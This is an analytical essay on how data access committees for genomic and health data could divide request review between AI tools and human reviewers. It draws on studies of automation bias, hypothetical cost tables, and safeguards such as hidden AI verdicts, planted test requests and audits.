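For *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators* (2024), Rahimzadeh, Baek and colleagues held 13 interviews with 17 committee members from seven countries between April and August 2022. All 17 rejected fully automating access. They doubted that software could handle sensitive requests that depend on social or cultural context, and some first wanted to know how participants and the public would react.

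Interviewees were much keener on help with paperwork. Request forms were 3 to 18 pages long, and the first check for missing information often delayed every later step. Interviewees wanted software to flag gaps, verify the applicant's identity and documents, and write to the applicant for anything missing. They also supported trials of software that tags datasets with their terms of use. One member of a nine-person committee thought colleagues would accept a system that did half the work.

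*Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* (Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 35 members, found similar hopes. Of the respondents, 86% expected software to improve record-keeping, 71% expected more consistent reviews and 63% expected faster ones. Only 9% saw no benefit. The most common worry was that software would be too complicated or annoying to use (49%, although the count printed beside that figure works out at 40%). Another 29% doubted that it would save much time, and 26% worried about security.

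In the same survey, ten respondents (29%) were interested in automatic decisions with no human review for data open to general research, and five (14%) for data limited to one disease. Eight (23%) were not interested at all. The paper's text puts support for automating certain types of request at 60%, but this seems to be the sum of three answers. Because respondents could choose more than one answer, the true figure could be as low as 29%.

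These answers are compatible with the interviews, since someone can accept automatic approval for the easiest datasets and still reject it for the whole process. But both studies are small and measure opinions, and Lawson, who has managed the DUOS software, co-wrote both. Committee members may be right that a person should check every request, but their opinion is not evidence that the person would catch the tool's mistakes.

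### How often people miss a tool's mistakes

Nobody appears to have tested whether data access committees catch AI errors. Rahimzadeh and colleagues called for studies comparing committees that use AI tools with committees that don't, but none seems to have appeared. The available evidence comes from people doing other kinds of checking.

In the most similar task, from *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the answers themselves and modelled the errors on those of real language models. Each worker saw ten tables, along with rules about which figures counted.

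| Error in the supposed AI answer | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| Mistyped number | 82% |
| Real number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Number that broke the rules on what counts | 31% |

Checking that a quotation really appears in a consent form resembles the first task, while deciding whether the quotation permits the project is more like the last. Committee members know consent forms much better than these workers knew emissions rules, so they would probably catch more than 31%. But the gap between the rows suggests that reviewers who are good at spotting slips can still miss the errors that matter most.

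People sceptical of AI caught more errors. A 75 pence bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference, perhaps because it was small. Workers spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they got it right or wrong, although those who took longer over the whole task did somewhat better. A minimum review time for each request would therefore be a weak safeguard by itself.

Professionals make these mistakes too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician. They worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult suggestions from GPT-4o. Doctors who received sound suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received suggestions with serious errors planted in them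 scored 73.3%. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice, but the course did not fully protect the doctors from AI errors.

It is less clear how much expertise helps. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the studies with strong effects had used online workers who had no stake in the result. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, a familiar task. When the supposed AI was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced readers' from 79.7% to 19.8%. The system had been right on the first ten images, which may have led the readers to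 trust it.

Committee members probably fall between the online workers and the specialists. They know the field, but 71% of those surveyed said committee service was not in their job description.

AI errors get through in legal practice as well as in experiments. By 9 June 2026, a database of court cases involving material invented by AI had 1,598 entries, according to the Law Gazette (2026). The database can't be used to work out an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers checked properly. A lawyer can catch an invented case fairly easily by looking it up. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender described legal research tools citing real cases that did not support the point, which is harder to catch. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) concludes that the few studies of legal AI measure such different things that a lawyer cannot use them to judge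 how far to trust a tool on a particular matter.

Showing doctors how reliable an AI's advice was likely to be improved their scores in a randomised trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each answer, calculated from three other models' judgements. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, but the uncertainty is wide (1.4 to 13.9 points), and the trial can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the rating. The traffic light would also fail whenever all the models misread a case in the same way.

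### What careful review costs

In a hypothetical example, a repository receives 1,000 requests, of which 50 are impermissible. Its tool flags 40 of these and clears the other 960 requests, including ten that are impermissible. Staff spend half an hour on each flagged request, or 20 hours in total, and refuse all 40. The repository then has to decide what to do about the 960 cleared requests.

A reviewer who reads each one from scratch, also for half an hour, catches seven of the ten mistakes, while one who relies on the tool spends five minutes on each and catches two.

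| Who checks the cleared requests | Wrongful releases | Total staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 20 hours |
| A reviewer who leans on the tool | 8 | 100 hours |
| A reviewer who reads afresh | 3 | 500 hours |

Reading afresh takes 400 more hours than relying on the tool and prevents five more wrongful releases, or one for every 80 extra hours. That may be too much time for summary data in a secure research environment, but it is reasonable to spend it keeping thousands of people's psychiatric records off an unapproved laptop.

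The careful reviewer would spend 500 hours reading all 1,000 requests with or without the tool, so it saves them no time. Its benefit is a second check, without which the reviewer would let through any of the 40 flagged requests they failed to spot, in addition to the three.

The repository would struggle to distinguish the two reviewers using its records. If neither wrongly refuses anyone, the careful reviewer approves 953 of the 960 cleared requests (99.3%) and the other approves 958 (99.8%). *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often reviewers reject a tool's output, why, and how long they take, but adds that someone must also examine individual cases. Rejection rates alone would be almost useless here. The repository has to measure a reviewer's success rate, or at least state it as an assumption, as *READY or Not* (2026) proposes for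 AI systems that rely on human review.

### Helping reviewers form their own view

The most direct remedy is to make people decide before they see the tool's answer. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes document-review software that hides the AI's evaluation until the reviewer has finished their own, then shows the two side by side and highlights the differences. A reviewer who has already written "refuse" has to change their mind to follow the tool.

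This does not remove the tool's influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images and then saw an AI's advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer on whether the share was above 25% to agree with the AI. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Time pressure didn't make such errors more frequent, though it seemed to make them larger. A committee could keep the corrections and reduce the risk of new errors by sending any change from "refuse" to "approve" to a second person.

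Reviewers can read first and still use AI in the early stages. The University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* describes a trial by four of its professors with law students, about 100 of them according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. Some used Gemini 2.5 Pro from the outset, while others used it only to edit their final draft. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that students who used AI from the outset later did better even without it. The trial tested legal reasoning rather than the ability to catch planted errors, so it does not show that early users would notice bad advice. But it suggests that a tool could gather the documents and explain unfamiliar terms, provided it withholds its recommendation until the reviewer has decided.

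#### Showing the clause instead of the verdict

A tool can also show the reviewer the clause it relied on. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Online workers checked the factual accuracy of 1,918 AI-written sentences with the help of an AI assistant, which searched the web for evidence and rated each sentence. Workers relied on the assistant too much when they saw its rating and confidence. When they saw only the search results and quotations, they did better if the assistant was right and no worse if it was wrong.

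For a data request, the equivalent is to show the relevant clause with the text around it and leave out the word "approve". A rating did help in the doctors' trial, possibly because the traffic light came from three other models and so gave the doctors new information, whereas the assistant's confidence score only repeated its own opinion. As workers in Jain and colleagues' study became better at the task, quotations stopped helping them and the assistant's more leading forms of help made them less accurate. A repository would therefore have to repeat its tests as its reviewers gain experience.

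Jain and colleagues also tried sending people only the doubtful cases. They ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and measured confidence by the share of runs that agreed. People then checked the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people could see the evidence.

Having people check only the cases where the model is unsure can save time, but it misses the mistakes the model makes with confidence. The published figures imply that about 125 of the 1,638 sentences nobody checked had a wrong rating, compared with about 111 of the 280 that people did check. If a model missed a restriction on page 13 of a consent form but was confident in its answer, nobody would review that form.

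#### Treating silence as a reason to stop

A tool needs different rules for when it finds no permission in a form and when it finds no restriction. If it finds no wording that allows the proposed use, it should stop the request and ask a person. If it finds no restriction, stopping would delay almost every request, because many forms have none. But accepting a finding of no restriction is also dangerous, because GPT-4.1 missed many restrictions in Boehringer's forms.

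The solution is to check for restrictions once per dataset instead of once per request. If the 1,000 requests in the example concern 100 datasets, two people could read every consent form, each spending half an hour per form, for a total of 100 hours. Later reviewers could then rely on an agreed list of restrictions. Of the surveyed committee members, 37% rarely or never consult the original form, so for some committees this would be the first time anyone had compared the form with the database entry.

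### Testing the reviewers

Airport security tests its screeners by sending fake weapons through the scanners. A repository could similarly add invented requests to the queue, each with a wrong recommendation from the tool, and block any data release that would result. With 20 such requests, the careful reviewer in the example would catch about 14 errors and the other reviewer about four. Twenty requests are enough to tell these two apart, but not to distinguish a reviewer who catches 60% of errors from one who catches 80%.

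It is uncertain whether planted errors also make reviewers more careful. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students about using AI. Those who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never encountered one. But this may be because careful students notice more fabrications. In the emissions experiment, workers who saw three wrong answers at the start were no better at catching later errors than workers who saw three right ones. Planted errors are therefore easier to justify for measuring review than for improving it.

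Random audits are a poor substitute for this measurement because wrongful releases are rare. If a perfect auditor reread 50 of the 958 requests approved by the reviewer who relies on the tool, the auditor would have about a 65% chance of finding none of the eight mistakes. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would need to reread about 240. Audits are still necessary because planted errors only test for problems that someone has thought of. Audits would find more mistakes if they concentrated on narrow consent and downloaded data.

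The effort needed to disagree with an AI also affects how often people do it. When Beck and colleagues made people supply the correct figure after rejecting the AI's answer, people rejected fewer answers. A review form that requires a paragraph for "refuse" but a single click for "approve" encourages the same behaviour. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking reviewers to give reasons for agreeing with a tool as well as for disagreeing, which is an easy change to make.

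### Limiting the damage

Some designs make each mistake less harmful without reducing the number of mistakes. A repository could give newly approved researchers access only within a secure research environment, and allow a download only after a person has read the request afresh. In the example, the eight wrongful releases would then be eight wrongful logins, which the repository could still revoke after an audit. This depends on working export checks, which UK Biobank's platform lacked in 2026. It also would not protect a group from stigma caused by a published result.

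Naming a person responsible for each approval gives that person a reason to review it carefully, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability. But naming someone can also become a way to assign blame. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal when reviewers are accountable for errors but keep getting more work than they can handle, and that the remedy is to limit the flow of work. The named person should therefore be able to slow the queue. If 960 careful readings take 480 hours and the committee has 200, the honest choices are to find more staff, let applicants wait, or openly exempt some types of request from full review.

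Researchers whose requests are refused need to be able to appeal to someone who took no part in the first decision and who reads the request before seeing the tool's answer. Software keeps records that make such appeals easier, as Rahimzadeh and colleagues pointed out in 2022. A low number of appeals would not show that refusals are sound. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* warns that people may not know the procedure or may fear the consequences, and a junior researcher who will need the same committee again next year has good reason not to appeal.

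Appeals also correct only wrongful refusals, because a refused researcher knows about the refusal, while participants will rarely hear of a wrongful release. The repository therefore has to look for wrongful releases itself.

### Who should make which decisions

How to divide the work between AI and human reviewers depends on how clear the rule is, whether someone can undo a mistake, and whether the decision needs authority that software lacks. The table applies these tests to decisions throughout the process.

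| Decision | Who should make it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is the request form complete? | Software alone, with audit | The answer is usually clear, and the applicant can reply if it is wrong |
| Does an ordinary summary table meet the minimum counts? | Software alone, with audit | The rule is exact, and software can compare the table with thousands of earlier ones |
| Should a suspicious login lose access for now? | Software alone, with audit | Waiting could allow a leak, and a person can restore access |
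| Are the applicant's identity and employer genuine? | Software with human approval | Records go out of date, and a wrongful refusal can damage a career |
| Does a project fit data open to all health research? | Software with human approval | The purpose will usually fit, but the project may still break another condition or harm a group |
| What does an old consent form allow? | People with software's help | Tools miss restrictions, and one careful reading serves every later request |
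| Does a study of tanning count as melanoma research? | People with software's help | The codes don't settle it, so someone has to judge what the lab is really studying |
| Could the findings stigmatise a group? | People with software's help | The answer depends on history and context that the request may leave out |
| May a trained model leave the secure environment? | People with software's help | The model may contain patients' records, and nobody can recall it after release |
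| What does "commercial use" mean in this repository? | People or communities only | The answer sets a rule for every later request |
| May researchers use a nation's samples for a new purpose? | People or communities only | The nation holds the authority, though it may choose to delegate it |
| Should a refused researcher's appeal succeed? | People or communities only | The researcher needs a fresh judgement from someone who can overrule the tool |

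"Software alone" should apply only to the narrow decision in its row. For example, a program can return an incomplete form to the applicant, but a person should confirm any final rejection.

Decisions can move up the table as evidence accumulates. The most likely candidate is matching requests to data open to general research, which is where DUOS's developers wanted to start. Suppose 360 of the 960 cleared requests in the example are of this kind and contain only one of the ten mistakes. If the careful reviewer reads just the other 600 and catches six of their nine mistakes, total review time falls from 500 hours to 320, and wrongful releases rise from three to four. Many repositories would accept one more wrongful release to save 180 hours, especially if they spent some of that time on the hardest requests. NIH's current rules would not allow this, because they require a committee to approve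 every request.

When the developer replaces the model or the repository starts accepting a new kind of data, a decision should return to a lower level of AI autonomy until the tool passes the same tests again.

### People are slow and inconsistent too

Supporters of automation can fairly object that this compares software with an ideal reviewer. Real committees are slow, and 29% of those surveyed blamed delays partly on members interpreting the same terms differently. In the DeepMind study, the AI's ratings were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual workers. *READY or Not* cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. If the tool is more accurate than the committee, a human check could add delay and mistakes.

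For some decisions this is right, and the repository should let the software decide. But much of the delay has little to do with human judgement. Missing information was the most common cause in the survey, at 71%, and software can deal with that before the committee meets without taking over the approval. Committees can also become more consistent by publishing how they interpret disputed terms and following their own precedents.

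Average accuracy also isn't enough to decide how to divide the work. A tool shared by 50 repositories will make the same mistake in all of them, whereas separate committees may misread a phrase in different ways. A reviewer who is less accurate than the tool overall can still help by catching errors the tool misses, as the DeepMind workers did on the sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest.

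A fair test would score the committee alone, the tool alone and the two together on the same past requests, because the separate scores don't predict how well they work together. Outside experts should agree on the correct answers beforehand. Where the tool alone does best, the committee would need a good reason to keep the decision. It would have good reason to keep deciding questions of policy, such as what "commercial use" should mean.
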